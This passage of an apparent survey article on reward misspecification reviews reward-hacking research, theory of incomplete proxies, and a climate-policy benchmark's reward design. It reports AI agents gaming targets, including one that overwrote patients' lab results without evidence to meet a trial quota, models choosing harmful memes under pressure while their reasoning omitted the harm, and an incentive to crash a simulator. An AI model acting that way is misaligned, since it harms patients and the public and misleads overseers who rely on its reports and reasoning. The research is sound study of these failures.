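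The clearest case is the traffic agent that maximises mean speed by controlling a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, where a ramp joins a motorway. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slows the others a little, while agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 90 km/h. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 100 km/h and the mean rises to 95 km/h, even though the passenger in the stopped car never reaches their destination.

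The pandemic agent uses the same kind of simulator as the town of 1,000 people described earlier. Its reward covers health and the economy but leaves out political consequences. The larger network tightens restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may provoke unrest. Someone who thinks a government should accept that risk would call the policy an improvement.

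The glucose case depends on a similar judgment. The agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and its reward is based on the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks reduce that risk but use more insulin. Pan and colleagues take the true objective to be the expected cost to a patient with little money, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. One visit therefore costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger network's treatment costs more overall. A later study using the same simulator, described below, takes health as the true objective and treats a reward that prioritises the cost of insulin as the faulty proxy.

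Sudden drops are a problem for testing, because good results from a small agent don't show that a larger one will behave well. Pan and colleagues report three detectors that try to identify bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

### Are wrong weights safer than wrong proxies?

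The counts suggest that they are, but nine cases can't establish it. The researchers chose the faults themselves, and the harm from a wrong weight depends on how wrong they made it. A weight of almost zero would have nearly the same effect as a missing penalty.

The count of one misweighting in four also depends on which results are included. When Pan and colleagues trained the misweighted Atari agent for longer instead of making it larger, the true objective rose and then fell. One of the researchers also compared the true scores of trained policies and labelled each policy acceptable or problematic. For the two misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labelled problematic. Including these results would raise the count to three in four. The Atari reward for not shooting did no harm on average, but some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of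 the level, where it survives without doing anything.

A better argument for the difference comes from theory. If every component measures the right thing and has a positive weight, the highest-scoring plan is still Pareto-optimal, however wrong the weights are. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider agents that value every attribute people value but trade them off differently. Assuming that the range of possible outcomes is bounded, they prove that such an agent can end up at any point on the Pareto front, including the one people like least.

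The worst point in the region is plan C, with a true score of −24. A weighted sum selects it if the weight on carbon is high enough and the weight on households is low enough. In larger problems the worst point can be much worse. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. At one end of its Pareto front, the agent serves the most meals and customer satisfaction is zero. Cross and colleagues prove that a harmful set of trade-offs exists, but not that a designer is likely to write one.

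An agent that optimises a wrong measure may not even choose a Pareto-optimal plan. Closing the complaints line makes plan B $1m less profitable and improves nothing, so ordinary plan B is better for everyone, but the agent prefers to close the line. Cross and colleagues also show that a measure can be almost entirely right and still lead to disaster. In their example, two trains approach a junction with four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent that values the other three settings as people do but values the crash most will choose the crash.

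### When a reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete reward eventually makes people worse off. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but the reward includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another.

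Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly without lowering the reward and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes. That would raise the reward, so the state could not have been final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. The reward includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

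| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the run, the reward and the true value rise together, so a designer who checked at the midpoint would conclude that the reward was working. After that, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls below its starting level.

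The second theorem gives conditions under which the true value ends up below any chosen level. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the set of feasible states above any given level of value must be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, under diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value, and eventually almost none. The proof for that case also requires that value and resource use are additive across attributes, and that the resources needed for an extra unit of an attribute never approach zero.

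With constant exchange rates, leaving something out can be harmless. Suppose the true value is x + 2y, resources limit x + y to 5, and the reward includes only y. Each unit that the agent moves from x to y raises the true value by 1, so maximising y is also best for people. This example comes from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, who examines what the argument against proxies assumes. Neth divides it into two premises:

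1. Maximising an incomplete reward drives every omitted attribute to its minimum.
2. It is bad for every omitted attribute to be at its minimum.

Neth accepts the first premise, which is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, but criticises the use of compactness to support the second. Compactness is too weak, because the theorem predicts a loss only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and it may not be able to. In the recommender example, if all four attributes start at 3, the true value rises from 12 to 14.1, so people gain from the incomplete reward. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, and a proxy can clearly fail even when there is such a level.

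Neth replaces compactness with *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Household supply meets this condition if no feasible profit for the region would make up for nobody having reliable power. Optimising a reward that omits household supply must then eventually leave the region worse off than today. This argument is more convincing than the original because it requires only a ranking of outcomes, not a scale on which value can fall without limit.

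Neth's conclusion applies only in the long run, and the proof doesn't show how soon the harm begins. The proof also covers omitted attributes but not wrong weights, which Cross and colleagues set out to address.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, or people can keep changing which attributes the reward includes. Neth objects that both require people to measure attributes they probably left out because they couldn't measure them. Neth instead suggests stopping the agent when things start getting worse, which requires less information. But someone still has to notice the decline, which is hard if the harm appears years later.

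### Why a proxy is rarely safe from hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward *unhackable* if no change of policy can both raise the proxy and lower the true objective. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any policy that scores higher on it cleans at least as many rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

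The robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true objective. If the agent may choose its actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true objective does, and useless ones that give every policy the same score. This holds even if only policies close to the best are considered.

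The regional planner example shows why. Suppose the reward prices a household at $3,000 instead of the true $4,000. The four plans rank in the same order at either price. Now suppose the planner can also choose a lottery that gives plan D with probability 0.65 and plan C otherwise.

| Option | True score | Score at $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| D | −6 | −5 |
| Lottery between D and C | −12.3 | −9.55 |
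| B | −14 | −8 |
| A | −16 | −12 |
| C | −24 | −18 |

Switching from the lottery to plan B raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, so the proxy is hackable. This happens because B is worth as much as a lottery with a 56 per cent chance of D when scored by the true objective, but one with a 77 per cent chance when scored by the proxy. The two scores rank B and the lottery in opposite orders whenever the chance of D is between those figures. To avoid this, the proxy would have to match the true objective in the relative sizes of the differences in value between plans, as well as in their order.

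This fault would do no harm in practice, since an agent that maximises either score picks D. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking but doesn't measure the risk. How wrong the chosen plan is matters more to a designer than whether the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

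### Hacking as a correlation that breaks down

Most of the proxies that Pan and colleagues tested correlated strongly and positively with the true objective, including some that led to hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define hacking for such proxies. Their definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true objective in the situations that a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, produces. Hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy does.

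Mean speed meets the requirement, because commutes are shorter when ordinary traffic moves faster. The correlation breaks down when cars stop indefinitely on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. This suggests penalising the agent for entering situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The correlation is r, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true objective rises by at least (2 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the true objective may have fallen. The agent should therefore maximise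 the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², which is called *regularisation*.

They tested this in three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives the median true score over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
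| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three tasks. In traffic and glucose control, training with the penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true objective did. In the pandemic task, it achieved only about 11 per cent. When a language model was trained on a reward learned from people's preferences, its true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with one.

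Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares only the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, these penalties gave no real improvement on the base policy. A glucose agent can bring the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, even though each action looks normal.

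These are the strongest results for any remedy in this section, but they somewhat overstate how well it works, because the table uses the best of several penalty strengths and choosing the best requires knowing the true score. The method also needs a tolerable base policy. If the region's present power stations already cause a harm that nobody measures, staying close to present practice preserves that harm.

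### Language-model agents under pressure to hit a target

Language-model agents often work without a numerical reward. They receive a target and some rules in words, and must decide what to do when the two conflict. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such conflicts, nearly half of them in healthcare and the rest in areas such as logistics, finance and research. The agent works in a simulated computer system with real files and commands. Some of the system's checks have deliberate loopholes. For example, one script tests whether a safety log exists but not whether its contents are genuine.

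In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database has 55 patients, of whom 30 are eligible and 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. Without any evidence, an agent running on Minimax-M2.7 treated the 25 results as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them with values within the limit.

Li and colleagues ran 12 models on two versions of every scenario. One version orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only describes the target as important. A panel of up to four models judged each run, and at least three of the four judges agreed on whether it was an intentional violation in 96.5 per cent of cases. These are the results for five of the models:

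| Model | Violations overall | Target only described | Target ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs. A direct order raised the rate for eight models, but most models also broke rules often without one. The rate was higher than in the previous model in four product families and lower in five, so newer models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules, which shows that an agent can face these targets without cheating, although with only 40 scenarios its true rate could be as high as 9 per cent. Li and colleagues warn that the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often violations occur in real use.

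A second experiment, in *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), varied the pressure on ten models that chose memes to post in a simulated market. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some of the memes were hateful or defamatory, or encouraged violence. The prompt always included a warning that harmful memes might be removed. In the high-pressure version, an agent also had to earn enough karma to stay in the market.

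Every model chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 39 to 61 per cent. The increase appeared in the first round, so it wasn't a response to losses. Sakib and colleagues attribute it mainly to the rule that eliminates agents, rather than to the karma reward or the threatening language. Removing posts didn't deter agents, which kept choosing harmful memes at high rates afterwards. The harmful choices didn't reliably increase returns either, as six of the ten models had a lower return under pressure than without it.

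Pressure also changed the models' written reasoning. When the models judged 92 of the memes outside the market, they called 88 per cent harmful. Inside the market under pressure, they mentioned harm or risk in their reasoning for only 53 per cent of the same memes. An overseer relying on that reasoning to spot harmful choices would miss many of them. In another version, where the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they mentioned harm more often in their reasoning but also recommended harmful memes even more often.

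Some models seem to resolve such conflicts much as a weighted sum would. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gives models a choice between taking a harmful action and losing a goal. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm have additive effects on the log-odds of the harmful choice. If this held at higher stakes, an important enough goal would outweigh any given harm, as in Brennan and colleagues' result for fixed linear weights.

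Making a model more averse to harm creates another problem if the model doesn't distinguish the harms that matter from those that don't. *ManagerBench* (2025) tests models on management decisions in which the more effective option harms people, and on control cases in which it damages only objects. Most of the leading models either chose the more effective option despite the harm to people or were so cautious that they also rejected it when it damaged only objects.

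## A climate-policy planner's reward, term by term

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues released their carbon-price benchmark, GCAM-Gym, along with its formulas, its weights and records of every run, so readers can examine a complete reward and see how each choice affected the results. Under this reward, a planner that never charged for carbon scored higher than four of the six other systems.

The benchmark runs on GCAM, a model developed by the American laboratory PNNL. PNNL's page *GCAM Global Change Analysis Model* describes a model of world markets that moves in five-year steps. In each of the seven periods to 2060, the planner can set a carbon price between $0 and $1,000 per tonne of CO2. The price makes fossil fuels more expensive, and GCAM calculates how producers and consumers respond.

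### Nominal and effective weights

The reward for each period is

r = 0.40 × climate + 0.30 × cost + 0.15 × equity + 0.15 × stability

and the return is the sum over the seven periods, without discounting. The components are:

- **Climate:** −(T − 1.5)² when the global temperature reading, T, is above 1.5°C, and 0 otherwise.
- **Cost:** −10 × C, where C is carbon-tax revenue divided by economic output.
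- **Equity:** −G, where G is the Gini coefficient of emissions per person across five world regions.
- **Stability:** −5 × (the proportional rise in the electricity price since the last period − 0.05) when the price rises by more than 5 per cent, and 0 otherwise.

The factors of 10 and 5 change the effective weights. The last column uses these weights to show how large a change in each quantity lowers one period's reward by 0.03.

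| Component | Nominal weight | Factor | Effective weight | Change that lowers the reward by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | Warming from 2.00 to 2.07°C |
| Cost | 0.30 | 10 | 3.00 | Tax revenue up by 1% of output |
| Equity | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | Gini coefficient up by 0.20 |
| Stability | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 | Electricity price up by 4 points beyond the 5% allowance |

Climate has the largest nominal weight, and equity and stability have equal ones, but nominal weights don't show how much each term matters. The effective weights are in different units, so weights of 3.00 for cost and 0.40 for climate don't mean that cost matters seven times as much. The exchange rates between terms are more useful: near 2°C, for example, a change of 0.07°C in one period affects the reward as much as tax revenue equal to 1 per cent of world output.

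Zhang and colleagues report accumulated cost, K, which is the sum of C over the seven periods multiplied by five years. Cost therefore lowers the return by 3.0 × K/5 = 0.6K. A tax that raised 1 per cent of output throughout the 35 years would have a K of 0.35 and lower the return by 0.21.

### Climate: a penalty from 1.5°C and a target of 2°C

From January to September 2026, the global average temperature was about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). If the simulator measures warming from the same baseline, the penalty starts at roughly today's temperature. Zhang and colleagues have not established which baseline the simulator uses.

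Because the penalty is squared, each additional tenth of a degree of warming above 1.5°C lowers the reward by more than the one before. Cooling from 2.5 to 2.4°C raises the reward by 0.076, while cooling from 2.0 to 1.9°C raises it by 0.036. Cooling below 1.5°C does not raise the reward any further.

A policy succeeds on the benchmark if the temperature reading for 2060 is at or below 2°C, but nothing in the reward changes at that threshold. A policy that ends at 1.99°C scores only 0.008 more in the final period than one that ends at 2.01°C, and extra tax revenue worth 0.27 per cent of output would cancel the difference. An agent that maximises the return therefore has no particular reason to stop just below 2°C rather than just above it.

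The reward also ignores everything after 2060. A carbon price in the last period adds to the cost penalty at once, but most of its effect on temperature comes later. *Policy*, from the IAMC, a consortium of climate-economy modellers, explains that decision-makers in GCAM don't know the future. Simulated firms therefore can't prepare for that price either, so an agent can gain by dropping it near the end. The planner in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) has less incentive to do this, because its final reward includes 15 further years of climate damage.

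### Cost: tax revenue in place of economic loss

Tax revenue is the carbon price multiplied by the emissions that remain, so it is a poor measure of what it cost to remove the rest. *GCAM Policies*, part of the model's documentation, gives a standard way to calculate that cost, which is to value each tonne cut at the carbon price needed to cut it and add up the results.

Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year, has an output of $100 trillion, and cuts emissions by one billion tonnes for every $10 added to the carbon price. These round numbers are only for illustration.

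| Carbon price | Emissions (bn tonnes) | Tax revenue ($tn) | Cost of the cuts ($tn) | Cost penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 | 30 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| $200 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.12 |
| $300 | 10 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| $400 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

At $100, revenue is six times the cost of the cuts, so the reward penalises a modest carbon price far more than its cost justifies. At $400, the cuts cost 8 per cent of world output, but the cost penalty is zero, the same as for doing nothing. Between $200 and $400, raising the price reduces both the climate penalty and the cost penalty, so these two terms favour raising it all the way to $400.

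A government can spend revenue or return it to households, so revenue isn't a loss to society in the way that an abandoned power station is. The proxy also treats net carbon removal as free, because the formula sets emissions to zero if the world removes more carbon than it emits. GCAM itself models payments for removal as a subsidy and, by default, limits their total value to a share of output.

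Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, calling K a proxy that measures revenue relative to output, "not discounted consumption loss or calibrated welfare". The turning point at high prices follows from their formula.

There is no single correct alternative, because the cost of cutting emissions is "not uniquely defined", according to IAMC's documentation, which lists lost output and lost consumption among the usual measures. But better measures were probably available. GCAM has been able to report changes in output and consumption since version 7, according to *Economy*, by JGCRI, the research institute that publishes the model's documentation. The benchmark uses version 9.1. A designer could compare economic output under each policy with output in a zero-price run. The JUSTICE planner already subtracts the cost of cutting emissions from output. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning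 for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* has a simpler solution, a cost that rises with the square of the effort to cut emissions, so deeper cuts always cost more.

The monetary units are uncertain too. JGCRI's *GCAM Policy Examples* gives carbon prices in 1990 dollars per tonne of carbon. The benchmark converts tonnes of CO2 to tonnes of carbon but doesn't adjust for inflation, so its $190 isn't worth the same as EPA's $190. If the output figures were in dollars of another year, the effective weight on cost would also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has independently validated the monetary units.

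### Equity and electricity prices

The equity term compares emissions per person in five regions: the rich countries, the former Soviet bloc, Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and Latin America. Each region counts equally, whatever its population. Zhang and colleagues state that the term measures neither the distribution of policy costs nor inequality within regions. Two policies with the same regional emissions therefore get the same equity score, even if rich countries pay for everything under one and poor countries do under the other.

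The equity score can also worsen when emissions fall and improve when they rise. Suppose the five regions emit 1, 3, 6, 8 and 12 tonnes per person, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.36. If every region cuts one tonne per person, the coefficient rises to 0.43 and the score worsens. If the two lowest emitters instead increase to 6 tonnes per person each, the coefficient falls to 0.15 and the score improves. The term would reward higher emissions in a poor region whether they accompanied better living standards or came from gas leaks.

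The effect is greatest when only one region still emits. If the other four have reached zero, the coefficient is 0.8, the highest value possible with five regions, and it drops to 0 when the last region stops. Progress towards zero can therefore increase the penalty until every region gets there. The weight of 0.15 limits the harm, because the penalty lowers a period's reward by at most 0.12.

The stability term depends on how fast electricity prices rise, not on whether people can afford electricity. A 25 per cent rise in one period lowers the reward by 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. The same rise spread evenly over five periods brings no penalty, nor do seven successive rises of 5 per cent, which compound to 41 per cent. After a sudden jump, prices can stay high without further penalty. A carbon price usually makes electricity more expensive, so the term favours introducing it gradually.

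### What the seven systems scored

Zhang and colleagues ran each system with ten random seeds. A seed's score is the best return among its completed policies, and the table gives the average of the middle half of the ten scores. The third column counts the seeds in which at least one policy met the 2°C target.

| System | Score | Seeds that met the target | Attempts per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | −0.708 | 10 | 24 |
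| Bayesian optimisation, started by a language model | −0.847 | 10 | 24 |
| PPO | −0.850 | 0 | 5 |
| Bayesian optimisation (GP-BO) | −0.900 | 10 | 24 |
| Random search | −0.918 | 8 | 24 |
| Language-model agent | −1.045 | 6 | 3 |
| Fixed price paths | −1.229 | 0 | 3 |

All ten PPO networks set a carbon price of zero in every period. The recorded temperature reached 2.256°C by 2060 and K was zero, so −0.850 is the score for having no carbon price.

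This is weak evidence about what PPO would learn in GCAM, because the networks had learned only in the simplified substitute. The networks also produce settings for low-carbon subsidies, closing coal plants and carbon removal, which have no effect in GCAM. If the substitute responded to those settings, the networks may have learned to rely on measures that did nothing in the test.

The language-model agent's low score is also hard to interpret because it had three attempts per seed, and the best of three will usually be worse than the best of 24. In a second set of runs with the same simulator, reward and timing of feedback, it met the target in eight seeds instead of six. Zhang and colleagues rank CMA-ES first, but only among the four systems that had 24 attempts.

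None of those four began from a zero price. CMA-ES started its search around $59 per tonne in every period. GP-BO drew its first paths from the whole range of settings, whose midpoint is $182. Random search started between $0 and $40 and then raised the price by up to $45 a period. Adding the zero-price path to every system's attempts would have guaranteed each seed a score of at least −0.850. The designers would also have seen, before any search, how high a score the reward gives inaction.

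### How a zero price can beat policies that meet the target

The cheapest policies with which GP-BO met the target had an average K of 0.458, again averaged over seeds. The 0.6K penalty lowers their return by 0.27, so they beat a zero price only if they reduce the other penalties by more than that.

Meeting the 2°C target exactly lowers the climate penalty in the final period by only 0.13, from 0.23 at 2.256°C to 0.10. Reductions in earlier periods are likely to be smaller, because temperature responds slowly to emissions. If the policy lowers the penalty by 0.03 in 2050, 0.08 in 2055 and 0.13 in 2060, it gains 0.24 on climate, loses 0.27 on cost and scores −0.88. Any penalty for a jump in electricity prices would lower the score further.

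The table can also pair one policy's score with a target that another policy met. Suppose a run with one seed includes a cheap policy that scores −0.86 and ends at 2.2°C, and a second policy that scores −0.95 and ends at 1.9°C. The seed's score is −0.86, but it counts as having met the target because of the second policy. The ten out of ten for CMA-ES therefore doesn't establish that its best-scoring policies kept warming below 2°C. Zhang and colleagues point out that a seed's best-scoring policy may differ from its cheapest policy that meets the target.

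The reward gives little support for the view that a zero price is better than those policies and that the 2°C target is too strict, though someone who accepted its exchange rates could argue this. Their position would be coherent if the cost term measured economic loss, but the term counts revenue, which can be several times the cost of the cuts at modest prices.

### Faults in the temperature readings

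After collecting the results, Zhang and colleagues found that a routine for checking the simulator's solutions changed the simulator's state. They reran one of GP-BO's policies with and without the check. The temperature in 2060 was −0.66°C with the check and 1.96°C without it, and the CO2 concentration was 113.7 parts per million with it and 467.5 without. They also found a scaling error in the check, and code that could use the previous year's climate reading when the current one was missing.

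The effect on this policy's score is limited because the climate penalty is zero below 1.5°C. The final penalty is zero at −0.66°C and 0.086 at 1.96°C. That difference is still larger than the 0.05 gap between GP-BO and the zero-price policy, and errors in earlier periods could add to it.

Of the 2,493 completed runs, 57 contained values outside the benchmark's declared limits. These runs affected 43 of the 210 combinations of system, setting and seed. The limits catch only gross errors. A reading of 1.5°C that should have been 1.9°C would pass. The fixed price path that reached 2.415°C would also pass, although a carbon price would not normally lead to more warming than no carbon price.

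Choosing the best of 24 attempts makes such errors more harmful, because a policy whose simulated temperature is too low is more likely to win. Search methods then propose similar policies because the first one scored well. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that rescoring the old winners isn't enough and a valid comparison needs new searches in a corrected simulator.

An agent trained directly on the step rewards could learn to crash the GCAM simulator. When GCAM fails to find a solution, the run ends, and the reward for that period is based on 1.5 times the worst value of each component so far. Because every component is zero or negative, a run that crashes early can score higher than a full run. If each period normally scores −0.12, a full run scores about −0.85, while a run that crashes in the second period scores −0.12 − 0.18 = −0.30. The published scores are not affected because they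 include only completed runs.

### Which findings hold

The analysis of the formula doesn't depend on any temperature reading. Cost lowers the return by 0.6K, and the cost penalty is zero when emissions are zero. The equity term doesn't depend on who pays, and the reward has no threshold at 2°C.

The finding that PPO set a zero price also holds, because it comes from a record of the agent's actions. The finding that PPO missed the target probably holds too. When Zhang and colleagues removed the faulty check, the zero-price policy's temperature rose from 2.256 to 2.291°C, and both values are above 2°C. They caution that this was a diagnostic, not a validated replacement.

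The zero-price policy's lead over GP-BO is less certain. Correcting the endpoint readings in the two examples would lower the zero-price score by 0.02 and the score of that GP-BO policy by 0.09. This would widen the gap if other errors followed the same pattern, but nobody has shown that they do. The lead of CMA-ES, the counts of seeds that met the target and the recorded trade-offs between cost and temperature all depend on the suspect readings. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between seeds and don't account for errors in the simulator.

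Outsiders can check this much because Zhang and colleagues published each component beside the total, kept the failed runs, and disclosed faults that undermine their ranking. With those records, anyone can rescore the saved policies with new weights, without running GCAM, and see whether a different policy comes first. Replacing tax revenue with a measure of lost output would take new runs, because the recorded cost component contains only the revenue ratio.

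## Constraints, thresholds and other ways to handle penalties

The carbon-price benchmark counts a policy as successful if it keeps warming to 2°C, but its reward has no threshold at that temperature. A designer who wants a limit can instead state it as a *constraint*, which the agent must not break however much it would gain. Suppose the regional planner wants the highest profit with emissions of no more than 60 kilotonnes. Plans A and B emit too much, and D earns more than C, so the planner picks D. No weight on emissions can select D, because D lies in a dent in the Pareto front.

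The choice changes if the limit applies only to average emissions. An agent that picks B with probability 0.8 and C otherwise emits 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 kilotonnes on average and earns $68m, compared with $50m for D. But it emits 70 kilotonnes four times out of five, which rules it out if the region chooses once and has a permit for 60 kilotonnes.

### How a limit sets a weight

A common way to enforce a limit on average emissions is the *Lagrangian method*. The agent maximises

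profit − λ × (emissions − 60)

where λ (lambda), the *multiplier*, is a weight that the program adjusts as it goes. The program raises λ when emissions are above the limit and lowers it when there is slack, but never below zero. Suppose it changes λ by 0.01 for each kilotonne above or below the limit.

| Round | Multiplier | Best plan | Emissions (kt) | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
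| 1 | 0 | A | 100 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | A | 100 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | B | 70 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | B | 70 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | B | 70 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | B | 70 | +0.1 |
| 7 | 1.2 | C (tied with B) | 20 | −0.4 |

The multiplier is then back at 0.8, and rounds 3 to 7 repeat, with four choices of B for every C, which is the 80:20 mix. With smaller steps, the multiplier settles close to 1.2, where B and C both score 68, the average profit of the mix.

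Plan D never appears, because in every round the agent maximises a weighted sum. An engineer who stops the program after round 6 and keeps the latest policy gets plan B, which exceeds the limit by 10 kilotonnes. To get D, the planner has to check each plan against the limit and discard A and B before comparing profits.

As an algorithm, constrained training is therefore a weighted sum whose weights change during training, but the designer supplies a limit in kilotonnes instead of a price per tonne. This matters if, for example, electricity becomes more expensive and every plan's profit doubles. With a fixed weight of 1.25, the selected plan changes from C to A, and emissions rise from 20 to 100 kilotonnes. With a limit on average emissions, the multiplier rises to 2.4 and emissions stay at 60 kilotonnes.

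The better response depends on the harm. If each tonne does $1,250 of damage, the region should emit more when cutting emissions becomes more expensive. If a permit limits it to 60 kilotonnes, it should stay within that limit despite the higher cost.

### Limits are value judgements too

A council that sets a limit of 60 kilotonnes because it is a round number has still made a trade-off. If only profit and emissions matter, choosing D means paying $1,667 per tonne for the cut from B but refusing to pay $938 per tonne for the further cut to C. These choices are consistent only if a tonne emitted above the limit does more harm than a tonne emitted below it.

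Small changes in a limit can also have large effects. Under any limit from 52 to just under 70 kilotonnes, the region builds D. At 51, it has to build C and loses $30m a year.

The multiplier helps people check whether a limit is set at the right level. A multiplier of 1.2 means that allowing one more kilotonne on average would raise profit by $1.2m. A council that learns this may decide that its limit is too strict, or that it can afford a stricter one.

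Some limits are impossible to meet. No plan emits 15 kilotonnes or less, so under that limit the multiplier would rise forever, and emissions would eventually outweigh everything else in the score. Limits can also conflict. If the council allows at most 50 kilotonnes and at most 5,000 households without reliable supply, plan C exceeds the household limit and plan D exceeds the emissions limit. Choosing D with probability 0.9 and C otherwise meets both limits on average, but neither plan meets both, so somebody has to decide which limit to relax.

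### Ranking goals instead of weighing them

A *lexicographic* rule compares plans on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The rule selects C if emissions come first and D if household supply comes first.

Strict rankings imply extreme trade-offs. If emissions rank first, a plan that emits 19.99 kilotonnes and earns nothing beats C, so the region gives up $20m a year to avoid 10 tonnes of emissions, or $2m per tonne. Measured quantities rarely tie exactly, so lower-ranked goals hardly ever affect the choice.

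Thresholds make a ranking of objectives less extreme. Suppose the planner first wants no more than 5,000 households without reliable supply, then no more than 60 kilotonnes of emissions, then the highest profit. Plans A and D meet the household threshold, and of these only D meets the emissions threshold. The order of the thresholds matters only when no plan meets all of them. If the emissions threshold were 50 kilotonnes, putting households first would still select D, but putting emissions first would select C.

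Another option is a tolerance, which keeps every plan close enough to the best one. If the planner accepts emissions within 35 kilotonnes of the lowest, C and D remain, and D wins on profit. Adding a plan that emits 10 kilotonnes and earns nothing lowers the cut-off from 55 to 45 kilotonnes, which eliminates D, so C wins. As with range normalisation, a plan that the planner doesn't choose has changed the result.

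### A delivery robot with ranked goals

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) compares ranked goals with fixed weights. In the main test, a simulated wheeled robot delivers to front doors in a residential town. Its first priority is to avoid steps of 10 centimetres or more, which it may not be able to climb, and its second is to stay off lawns.

A pretrained network proposes 16 paths at a time. The ranking method shifts each path away from the grass in small adjustments, without increasing the step risk. It then filters the paths by step risk, lawn and progress, with a tolerance for each. The adjustments use a multiplier on step risk:

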